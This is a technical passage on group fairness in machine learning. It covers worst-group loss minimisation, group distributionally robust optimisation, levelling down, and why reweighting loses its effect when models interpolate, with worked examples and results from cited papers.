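Bosák and colleagues also constructed a small problem that their method can't solve. The network has a single rectified linear unit (ReLU) and two parameters, w and b. Every example has the same feature value, so the output is always max(0, w + b). Of 1,000 examples, 100 have the label 1 and the rest have 0. The loss is the mean squared error, which is constrained to be at most 0.25 in a group of 20 people, 15 of whom have the label 1.

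Any output between 0.5 and 1 meets the constraint, and 0.5 has the lowest loss. But if w + b starts below zero, the output is 0 and a small change in either parameter leaves it at 0, so the gradients of the loss and the constraint are both zero. The group's error is 0.75, which violates the constraint by 0.5. The multiplier changes as a result, but it multiplies a gradient of zero. The penalty-barrier method, SSL-ALM and Switching Subgradient therefore all stay where they started, however far that is from a model that meets the constraint.

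Ordinary training gets stuck at the same point, but this hardly matters without the constraint, because the stuck model's loss is 0.10 and the best possible is 0.09. A developer who watched only the loss would see nothing wrong. In a large network, some units are nearly always active, and a new random start would often fix the problem, so the example doesn't show that constrained training usually fails. But it rules out a general guarantee that training will reach a model that satisfies the constraints from any starting point. Accordingly, the convergence theorem for the penalty-barrier method shows only that training approaches stationary points of the Lagrangian, which include points that violate the constraints.

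## Minimising the loss of the worst-off group

A lender who puts a ceiling on each group's loss has to decide how high it should be. If it is too low, no model can meet it, and if it is too high, it protects nobody. Minimising the worst-group loss avoids this decision by looking for the lowest ceiling that some model can meet:

minimise over h: max over a of L_a(h)

A model that minimises the worst-group loss is minimax fair. Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, allow a tolerance γ, so a model also qualifies if its worst-group loss is within γ of the minimum. They relate the criterion to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours making the worst-off group as well off as possible. They study people who adapt to a published rule, such as students who pay for test tutoring, when some groups can afford this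 more easily than others.

### Turning a ceiling into weights

The maximum has a kink wherever two groups' losses cross, which slows down gradient methods. The usual way round this is the epigraph form, which Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, discuss for linear regression. It adds one more number, t, to the problem:

minimise t subject to L_a(h) ≤ t for every group a

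Each group's constraint has a multiplier q_a ≥ 0, so the Lagrangian is

t + Σ_a q_a(L_a(h) − t) = Σ_a q_a L_a(h) + t(1 − Σ_a q_a)

If the multipliers added up to anything other than 1, the learner could lower the Lagrangian without limit by making t very large or very negative. The opponent therefore has to choose multipliers that add up to 1. The terms in t then cancel, which leaves a game over group weights:

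minimise over h, maximise over q: Σ_a q_a L_a(h)

For any given model, the opponent's best response is to put all the weight on the group with the highest loss, which gives back the original maximum. At a saddle point, any group with a loss below the maximum has zero weight, by complementary slackness.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is the same problem with a different interpretation. The weights q describe the mixture of groups in a population that the model might face in future, and the model should do well on any such mixture.

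### The same two losses under every formulation

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and the groups' losses are

L_A = 0.05 + θ² and L_B = 0.20 + (1 − θ)²

Group A makes up 80% of the data and has its lowest loss at θ = 0, while group B has its lowest loss at θ = 1. If group B has a share q of the total weight, the slope of the weighted loss is 2(θ − q), so the minimum is at θ = q. Choosing a model is therefore the same as choosing group B's weight.

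| Formulation | θ, and B's share of the weight | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.840 | 0.240 |
| Ceiling: L_B ≤ 0.5 | 0.452 | 0.255 | 0.500 | 0.304 |
| Limit on the difference: L_B − L_A ≤ 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.276 | 0.476 | 0.316 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.330 |
| Sum of squared group losses | 0.543 | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.357 |
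| Worst-group loss | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.381 |

The ceiling on group B's loss requires (1 − θ)² to be at most 0.3, which gives θ = 0.452. The weighted slopes of the two groups' losses must balance at that point, so 0.8 × 0.452 = (0.2 + λ) × 0.548 and the multiplier λ is 0.461. Each member of group B then counts 1 + 0.461/0.2 = 3.3 times as much as under ERM. The limit on the difference between the groups' losses has a multiplier of 0.275, which moves that much weight from group A to group B.

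At the worst-group optimum, the weights are 0.425 and 0.575. Inverse-frequency weights do not reach these values and leave group B with a loss of 0.45, because they depend on group sizes, not group losses.

Manoj and Patel study a family of objectives that raise each group's loss to a power and add up the results. The row with squared losses uses a power of 2. A power of 1 treats the groups equally, and higher powers move the answer towards the worst-group optimum, so a developer who finds that optimum too extreme can choose a power in between.

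### Algorithms that search for the weights

The optimal weights are easy to calculate here but not for a real model. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, find them by playing the game in rounds. The weights start at the groups' shares of the data. In each round, the learner trains the model with the lowest weighted loss, and the opponent multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηL_a), where η is a step size. Only the ratio between the weights matters. With η = 1, the example goes as follows:

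| Round | B's share of the weight | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.170 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.257 | 0.496 |
| 5 | 0.545 | 0.347 | 0.407 |
| 10 | 0.574 | 0.379 | 0.381 |

The rounds converge because the learner's best model changes smoothly with the weights. In problems like the loan example, where the best model changes abruptly, the guarantee covers only a randomised model that picks among the models from all the rounds. For K groups, the randomised model's worst-group loss is within ε of the minimum after (ln K)/(2ε²) rounds. With a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds for two groups and 6,900 for four.

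A second algorithm by Diana and colleagues minimises the average loss while keeping the worst-group loss under a ceiling the developer chooses, as in the second row of the earlier table. This is useful because several models can share the lowest worst-group loss but differ in average loss, and a slightly higher ceiling sometimes lowers the average substantially. The number of rounds proven to be enough is much higher than for the first algorithm, about 250 billion for two groups and a tolerance of 0.01, so in practice developers have to rely on the algorithm converging sooner.

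The ceiling can also apply to false positives. Minimising the worst group's false positive rate alone would be pointless, because a model that always predicts "no" has a rate of zero. On the COMPAS reoffending data, the most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping every group's rate at 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and capping it at zero gave 44%.

Neural networks need smaller steps. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the group DRO update that most later work uses:

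1. Draw a group at random, with equal chances, and one example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's weight.

Each step uses a small batch. An earlier method picked out the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their method instead changes the group weights gradually, and it adds less than 5% to the training time. For convex losses, they prove that the average of the models over T steps approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T.

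### Where the correspondence breaks

Every answer in the two-loss example is ERM under some set of weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove that this holds for worst-group loss whenever the losses are convex and the sets of models and mixtures are convex and compact. It can fail without convexity. Suppose a lender has only three models, with these errors:

| Model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suits A | 5% | 30% |
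| Suits B | 30% | 5% |
| Compromise | 20% | 20% |

The compromise has the lowest worst-group error, but no set of weights selects it. With equal weights, its weighted error is 20%, while the other two models have 17.5%. With any other weights, one of those two has a weighted error below 17.5%. A lender willing to choose between models at random doesn't need the compromise, since tossing a coin between the other two gives both groups an expected error of 17.5%.

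In Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample for a continuous parameter, the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. They add that under mild conditions some weights give the weighted loss zero slope at the minimax model. That point may be a maximum or a saddle rather than a minimum, as in the earlier cosine example. Theory offers little help here because even recent guarantees for general non-convex min-max problems, such as those in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (Khan and Xu, 2026), cover only near-stationary points.

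Even where the right weights exist, finding them requires solving the min-max problem, so developers often use inverse-frequency weights instead. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two approaches on three datasets. Waterbirds contains bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. For CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, the model predicts hair colour, and the groups combine hair colour with sex. For MultiNLI, it predicts whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and the groups depend on the answer and on whether the sentence contains a negation. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

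| Dataset | ERM | Inverse-frequency weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Fixed weights achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI they did worse than ERM, apparently because they put too much emphasis on the rarest group at the expense of the others. (All these results depend on stopping the networks from fitting every training example, since group DRO has little left to act on once every group's training loss is near zero.)

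### When equality harms both groups

In the two-loss example, minimising the worst-group loss also makes the losses equal. This is common with two groups, because when lowering one group's loss raises the other's, the best compromise is often where they meet. It stops being true when one group is much harder to predict. Suppose the constant in group B's loss is 1.20 instead of 0.20:

| Aim | θ | A's loss | B's loss |
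|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-group loss | 1 | 1.050 | 1.200 |
| Equal losses | 1.075 | 1.206 | 1.206 |

Group B's loss is lowest at θ = 1. Making the groups' losses equal requires moving past that point, which adds 0.156 to group A's loss and 0.006 to group B's. It also requires a weight of −0.075 on group A.

Diana and colleagues point out that a minimax model is never worse for any group than a model with equal losses across groups. When all groups have the same loss, that loss is also the worst-group loss, so it can't be below the lowest achievable worst-group loss. No group in the minimax model has a loss above that minimum. Minimax training also needs only nonnegative weights, so a convex loss stays convex and methods such as weighted linear regression still give exact solutions.

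Experiments on real data compared minimising the worst group's error with equalising errors across groups. When predicting bicycle rentals in Seoul with the seasons as groups, equalising raised the errors for autumn and winter to the worst-group level without lowering the error for any other season. On COMPAS, with groups defined by race and sex, the minimax model's errors ranged from 29.5% to 32.5%, while the equal-error model's were all between 38% and 39%. Both sets of figures come from the training data.

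The COMPAS gap is surprisingly large. If a model could raise one group's error without affecting the others, every group could have had an error of 32.5%. Diana and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of such models. Some of it may come from the training method, which is only a heuristic for minimising classification errors.

### Levelling down and the case for parity

Philosophers call it levelling down when someone achieves equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness measures lead to this, or to making every group worse off. They attribute this to measuring only how performance is distributed, which can only prompt changes to the distribution. They call the result "strict egalitarianism by default" and note that it conflicts with the field's presumed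 purpose of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups. They propose a framework based on harms instead.

Experiments in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) support the charge. Every existing fairness method they tested on CelebA lowered accuracy for both men and women, averaged over 13 labels. The methods still looked successful by the usual measures because a worse classifier can have a smaller gap between groups. A random or constant classifier, for example, satisfies equalized odds perfectly. A paper that reported only average accuracy and the gap would make this look like an ordinary trade-off.

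Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by the error of the worst-off group and collecting more data on that group. Since their dataset was fixed, they generated synthetic images for whichever group was doing worst on held-out data. With four groups, defined by sex and the label, this raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% and cut the equal opportunity gap from 22.0 points to 12.3, while average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. With only two groups and fewer images, worst-group accuracy rose from 85.7% to 85.9% but the equal opportunity gap grew from 23.2 points to 25.0, so whether that model became fairer depends on the measure used.

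The criticism is most persuasive when the losses measure harm well and a good result for one person does not harm anyone else. In medical diagnosis, for example, misdiagnosing more people in group A does not make anyone in group B healthier.

The case for parity is stronger when the recorded labels are biased or when the gap in approval rates is itself the concern. Worst-group loss, like equalized odds, depends on those labels, so a minimax model can reproduce any bias in them. Even with accurate labels, a minimax model can leave a large gap in approval rates, as the perfect classifier does in the loan example.

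Minimising the worst-group loss also places no limit on how much lower the better-off group's loss may be. If group B's error can't go below 12%, an error of 1% in group A is as acceptable as one of 11%. This matters when people compete for a fixed number of places, because strong applicants in group A who are assessed accurately may win places over equally strong applicants in group B who are misjudged. A parity rule also gives a lender a reason to collect better data on group B, since the lender may not serve group A better than group B, whereas a minimax rule lets the lender stop at whatever the present data allow.

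Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that arguments like these could justify levelling down, but object that fairness researchers don't do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it in practice. Reporting each group's loss alongside the gap between groups would at least show when levelling down happens.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

The methods so far need to know each training example's group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, assume only that every group makes up at least a share α of the population. They minimise the highest average loss over all reweightings of the data that stay within a certain distance of the original weighting.

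The distance is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (w − 1)², where w is an example's weight and the weights average 1. Putting all the weight on one group gives its members a weight of at most 1/α, and the divergence is then at most 1/α − 1. For α = 0.2, every group therefore lies within a distance of 4, so the highest loss within that distance is an upper bound on the worst-group loss. Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of (1/α − 1)², or 16 here, which also gives an upper bound, but a looser one.

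The method can train without searching over the weights. It fixes a threshold η and minimises the average of (ℓ − η)² over the examples whose loss ℓ is above η, ignoring the rest. In a gradient step, each remaining example counts in proportion to how far its loss exceeds η. With a threshold of 1, an example with a loss of 2.2 has six times the influence of one with a loss of 1.2. The developer tunes η like any other setting.

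Hashimoto and colleagues were concerned about services that retrain on data from their own users. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a certain accent, some of them leave, the next model has less of their speech to learn from, and it works even worse for those who stay. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ERM started out fair, but in most runs one group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds of retraining. The robust method kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

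They also built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and asked 1,000 online workers to use the systems to retype tweets. The robust method raised median satisfaction among those given African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the other workers. This is indirect evidence about real users, because the workers didn't necessarily speak the dialect they were typing and the figures come from a simulation of user behaviour based on their answers.

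A serious weakness, which Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method protects whoever has a high loss, and they may be outliers or people with wrong labels instead of a disadvantaged group. The problem is worst when the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With a radius of 16, a classifier that misjudges 6% of people already has a worst case of 100%, because the opponent can put all the weight on the mistakes, even though no group making up 20% of the population could have an error above 30%. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that the method is unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the groups that need protection are known and may not be the ones with high losses.

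### Groups that are simply hard to predict

A related difficulty arises with known groups, because a group's loss may be high only because the available features predict the outcome poorly. In the example where group B's loss can't fall below 1.20, worst-group training puts all the weight on group B and lets group A's loss rise to 1.05, when it could have been 0.05.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by minimising the worst excess loss across groups. A group's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss achievable for that group. In the example, the excess losses are θ² and (1 − θ)², so the larger of the two is minimised at θ = 0.5. Group A's loss falls from 1.05 to 0.30, and group B's rises from 1.20 to 1.45.

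Each group consists of patients who had the same combination of medical tests. The method reduced worst-group loss by up to 79% compared with earlier methods, though part of that improvement may come from a new way of sharing information between groups. Estimating the lowest achievable loss requires training a separate model for each group, which is difficult when a group is small. Excess loss also treats the limits of the data as given. If a lender predicts badly for group B because it has never collected useful records on them, measuring group B against that low standard would excuse the lender's failure to collect better data.

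Privacy protection also makes small groups harder to help. Differentially private training limits the size of each example's gradient, so that no one person has much influence, and then adds noise. The limit can cancel the extra weight given to a small group's examples. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) instead draw more examples from highly weighted groups and adjust each group's gradient limit to keep the privacy guarantee. This gave substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods without lowering average accuracy.

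### Worst-group weights for language models

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied group DRO to language models, using groups of problems instead of groups of people. They trained models to solve reasoning problems by trial and error, grouped the problems by how often the current model solved them, and updated the groups as the model improved. One version gave more weight to groups with high average losses. A separate version kept the weights equal but used a shadow price to shift attempts towards problems where extra attempts would make the training signal less noisy, without increasing the total number of attempts.

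The table shows the relative improvement in pass@8 (the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts) over standard training.

| Model size (parameters) | Reweighting the problems | Reallocating the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| 4 billion | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| 8 billion | 9.0% | 9.2% |

These gains are in overall accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, so they show that worst-group weights can make training more effective, but not that the weights protect a group.

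Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had more trouble with the standard update in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate three specialist models, for mathematics, code and following instructions, treating each subject as a group. The measured losses were so noisy that the worst subject changed 52 times in 145 steps. On more than half of the steps without a spike, the gap between the worst subject and the next worst was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise.

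At one point, the loss on code rose to about 30 times its usual level, which raised code's weight from 0.30 to 0.56. The weight stayed high for the rest of training, even though code was no longer the worst subject. This happened because each update multiplies the old weights, so the ratio between two groups' weights depends on the running total of the differences in their losses. A spike stays in that total until later differences cancel it out.

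Chen and colleagues made three changes. They cap each loss relative to its recent median, recompute the weights at every update instead of carrying them forward, and define the worst subject as the one that has declined most from its own best level. The resulting model came first against other recent methods on most of six benchmarks. A lender using group DRO with small batches could face the same problem, because a few unusual applicants can make a small group's measured loss spike.

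## Why weights lose their effect when a model fits its training data

Group DRO shifts weight towards the group with the highest training loss. A large neural network can often fit every training example exactly, making it an interpolating model and bringing every group's training loss close to zero. If every loss ℓᵢ is zero, then Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ is zero for any positive weights. The same model therefore minimises the average loss, every reweighted loss and the worst-group loss, but it can still do badly on new members of a small group.

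### Constraints that an interpolating model meets automatically

Suppose a network has memorised the lender's 1,000 applicants. On the training data it approves every repayer and rejects every defaulter, so its error is zero for both groups. It therefore satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds, any ceiling on a group's loss and any limit on the difference between the groups' losses, however small the slack. Because no constraint is violated, the multipliers don't rise, and a Lagrangian method ends up doing the same as ERM.

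A demographic parity constraint still has an effect when the rates of true labels differ by group. An interpolating model approves the training applicants at their groups' repayment rates, 60% and 30%, a gap of 30 points. No model can close that gap and still fit every label, so the multiplier keeps rising until the model gets some training examples wrong. The four-fifths rule still binds for the same reason. If both groups repaid at the same rate, an interpolating model would automatically meet these constraints too.

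Even for demographic parity, the multiplier affects an interpolating model only once it is large enough to flip training labels, as in round three of the loan example. The model then fits the new labels, whatever their weights. Kamiran and Calders' relabelling can therefore change such a model's approval rates on the training data, but their reweighing can't, because it leaves every label unchanged.

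### Why different weights lead to the same model

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and the weights might still influence which one training finds. A small example shows why this influence fades under the logistic loss.

Suppose the lender has records of only two people, a repayer from group B with an income of x = 1 on some scale and a defaulter from group A with x = −1. The model approves anyone for whom ux + b is above 0, so its cut-off is −b/u. If the repayer counts ten times as much as the defaulter, the weighted loss is

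10 log(1 + e^(−(u + b))) + log(1 + e^(−(u − b)))

The table shows where gradient descent puts the cut-off, starting from u = b = 0 with a step size of 0.01.

| Steps | Cut-off, equal weights | Cut-off, weights of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0 | −0.18 |
| 100,000 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 100 million | 0 | −0.07 |

The model classifies both people correctly within the first 100 steps, but the logistic loss never reaches zero, so training keeps lowering it by making u larger. Once b settles at half the logarithm of the weight ratio, or 1.15, the cut-off is −1.15/u, which moves back towards 0 as u grows.

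A cut-off of 0 is the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. It depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analysed this effect formally for weights fixed in advance, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. The cut-off moves back towards 0 very slowly, because u grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A developer who stops training early therefore keeps much of the weights' effect.

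### Weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings made no visible difference.

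The networks also agreed about individual photographs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test photograph the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine networks, which removes some of the randomness, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

The effect of weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the more extreme weightings needed over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while developers usually train BERT for three or four. Weights can therefore work in ordinary use, partly because training stops before their effect fades.

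An L2 penalty, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. In the two-person example, the penalty stops u from growing, so the cut-off stays below 0. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit parameter size and didn't restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton find the role of the L2 penalty perplexing, because the effect of a given weight then depends on a setting unrelated to the groups.

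### Group DRO with and without strong regularisation

The group DRO experiments of Sagawa and colleagues showed how much regularisation matters for the worst-off group. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
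| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard regularisation, ERM and group DRO both fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. Group DRO then did no better than ERM on CelebA but was 17 points better on Waterbirds, so Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion that it brings no improvement in this setting does not hold on Waterbirds. Either the weights still influenced which interpolating solution training found, or the difference was partly chance.

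Regularisation made ERM worse on the smallest groups. The L2 penalty was up to 10,000 times its usual strength, so the network could no longer fit all the training data, and under ERM the errors fell mainly on those groups. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7%, while group DRO's stayed at 97.5%. Regularisation alone therefore doesn't protect small groups, but it restores the trade-off between groups, so the weights can affect the result again.

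The right kind of regularisation also depends on the task. On the sentence data in MultiNLI, a stronger L2 penalty didn't help, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 11 points.

Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and test. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_a to each group's training loss before comparing the groups, where n_a is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group, which has 56 images, and would add 0.04 for a group of 3,000. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

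### A proof that covers changing weights

Group DRO changes its weights throughout training, so a proof about fixed weights doesn't cover it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to methods whose weights change.

When a linear model is trained with squared loss, each gradient step adds some multiple of each training example to the parameters. The weights change only the multiples. Suppose the two training examples are (1, 0, 1), with label 1, and (0, 1, 1), with label −1. If the parameters start at zero, they always have the form (a, b, a + b), and only a = 1, b = −1 fits both labels. A model that fits the data therefore ends at (1, −1, 0), whatever the weights.

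Zhai and colleagues tested this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The model converged to the same parameters under ERM, inverse-frequency weighting and group DRO. Adding a small L2 penalty did not change this, but a penalty 100 times larger did.

They also proved that the outputs of very wide neural networks converge in the same way under squared loss. With an L2 penalty, if the training loss falls below ε, the network's outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε. A penalty therefore has to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before it can help.

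The paper's title is more general than its proofs, which assume that training continues indefinitely and, in most cases, that the weights settle at positive values. The neural network results apply only to extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear models. Sagawa and colleagues found large gains with early stopping, which these assumptions exclude. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge those gains but cite two benchmark studies in which such methods rarely beat ERM on realistic tasks, even with early stopping.

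### Fairness penalties on chest X-rays

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, looked for the same problem in fairness penalties. They trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and measured the difference in its AUC between men and women. AUC is the probability that the network gives a patient with the condition a higher score than a patient without it. The table shows the average gap over the five conditions.

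| Training | Gap, training | Gap, validation | Gap, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal losses | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Equal positive rates | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

The training gap was almost zero without any penalty, so the penalties had little to correct. Cherepanova and colleagues add that penalties can make a network less fair on new data than ordinary training does. That claim has weaker support, because the test set has only 234 images. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, every method had a gap of about 0.01 or less. A gap in AUC is also a poor test of the penalty on positive rates, because that penalty targets a different quantity.

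The penalty on losses cut the average test gap between men and women by about 40%, but it widened the gap between age groups. Applying the penalties to the validation data instead didn't reduce the average test gap.

Their face recognition experiment is more worrying because the penalty did have an effect there. It made training accuracy more equal between men and women but greatly reduced accuracy, and the gap on new people stayed close to what it was without a penalty.

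### Losses that build in a margin

A developer who wants the network to fit all its training data can change the loss so that group B keeps a larger margin. Zhai and colleagues describe several such losses, and the two-person example shows which have a lasting effect.

Subtracting a constant δ from the repayer's score during training works almost like a weight of e^δ, so its effect fades too. Dividing the repayer's score by 2 has a permanent effect. Training then moves the cut-off to −1/3, twice as far from the repayer as from the defaulter.

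A developer can also keep the weights and replace the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly for confident predictions. If m is an example's score in the direction of the correct decision, the logistic loss shrinks like e^(−m). With a loss that shrinks like 1/m, weights of 10 to 1 leave the cut-off at about −0.37 however long training continues. The theory behind these results is for linear classifiers, so the developer would still have to test the losses on a real network.

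### Removing examples and retraining the last layer

Subsampling deletes examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Deleting an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero, which the proofs above don't allow. Deleting examples can move the maximum-margin boundary, because the nearest remaining example from a large group may be further from it.

When Byrd and Lipton removed many photographs of one class from the training data, their networks labelled more test images as the other class, and giving the remaining photographs extra weight didn't correct this. They suggest subsampling as an alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough. But subsampling can discard most of the data. A balanced version of Waterbirds would keep 56 images from each of four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795.

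Last-layer retraining reduces the amount of balanced data needed. The developer trains the whole network normally, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on a small balanced set. This assumes that the network already computes useful features, such as the shape of a bird, and that only the last layer relies too much on misleading ones, such as the background. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced the method as deep feature reweighting and recommended taking the balanced set from data the network hadn't seen. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that the method matched group DRO in the original experiments, which used a balanced set a quarter of the size of the training data.

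### The position in 2026

The smallest groups in Sagawa and colleagues' three datasets had 56, 1,387 and 1,521 training examples. In eight of Delzer and Bender's nine tests of the remedies, the smallest group had only eight training images and two validation images. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for four of the nine tests.

| Task | Misleading feature | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Generated examples |
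|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Last-layer retraining often did almost nothing because the network had already interpolated the retraining images. Delzer and Bender took these 32 images from the original training set, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero before retraining began. The exception was the follicle data, where each group had 93 retraining images and the network classified only 81.6% of the retraining images correctly. This is a fair test of retraining when a developer has no spare data, but not of the method as its inventors recommended it.

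Group DRO was also at a disadvantage because it started from a network that ERM had already trained, often to a very low loss. It still improved average accuracy across the groups in every test, though usually by a moderate amount.

The last column shows counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds new examples instead of reweighting existing ones. It edits images until the network changes its decision, then asks an expert whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label. This method had the best average accuracy across groups in six of the nine tests, which fits the theory that an interpolating model depends on its examples and not on their weights. However, Bender helped invent it, and the "expert" was a second network trained on balanced data, so the method used information that the others lacked.

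Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, take the training signal partly from validation data. Their bilevel group DRO solves one problem inside another:

1. The inner problem trains the last layer on the training data. It uses group DRO with an L2 penalty and a charge of (η/2)‖q − 1/G‖² for moving the group weights q away from equality, where G is the number of groups.
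2. The outer problem chooses η and the rest of the network's parameters to minimise the worst group's loss on the validation data.

Fitting the training data no longer brings the whole objective to zero, because the validation loss can still be high. Shen and colleagues tested the method on groups that change between training and use. In their version of CelebA, for example, none of the blond men in the training or validation data wore glasses, but all of those in the test data did. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

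| Method | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 59.2% (92.7%) | 34.8% (87.8%) |
| Last-layer retraining | 65.5% (89.4%) | 40.8% (87.9%) |
| Bilevel group DRO | 77.0% (90.1%) | 57.9% (79.1%) |
| Bilevel, with protection against changes within groups | 82.8% (90.1%) | 57.4% (78.5%) |

The gains for the worst group are large, but average accuracy on CivilComments fell by almost nine points. Some of the improvement may also come from extra data, since the bilevel methods train most of the network on validation examples that the other methods use only for choosing settings. A large enough network could fit those examples too, and the guarantee that Shen and colleagues prove weakens as the smallest validation group shrinks. They report that existing methods already perform about equally well on benchmarks where only the group sizes change, and that more tuning doesn't help.

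## Why a constraint met in training fails on new data

A network that fits every training example can meet a constraint in training and still break it badly on new people. Simpler models miss their limits on new data too, though usually by less. There are three causes:

- Sampling error: the training examples are only a sample, so a group's rate among them differs by chance from its rate in the whole population.
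- Selection: training searches many models for one that meets the limit, and tends to find one whose measured gap is smaller than its true gap.
- A changed population: the people who apply later differ from those in the training data.

More data of the same kind reduces sampling error and selection but does nothing about a changed population.

### How unfair a fair classifier can look

Suppose a classifier approves exactly 50% of each group in the population, and the lender tests it on 800 people from group A and 200 from group B. A rate p measured on n people has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 1.8 points for group A and 3.5 for group B. The standard error of the gap combines the two:

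√(0.25/800 + 0.25/200) = 0.0395

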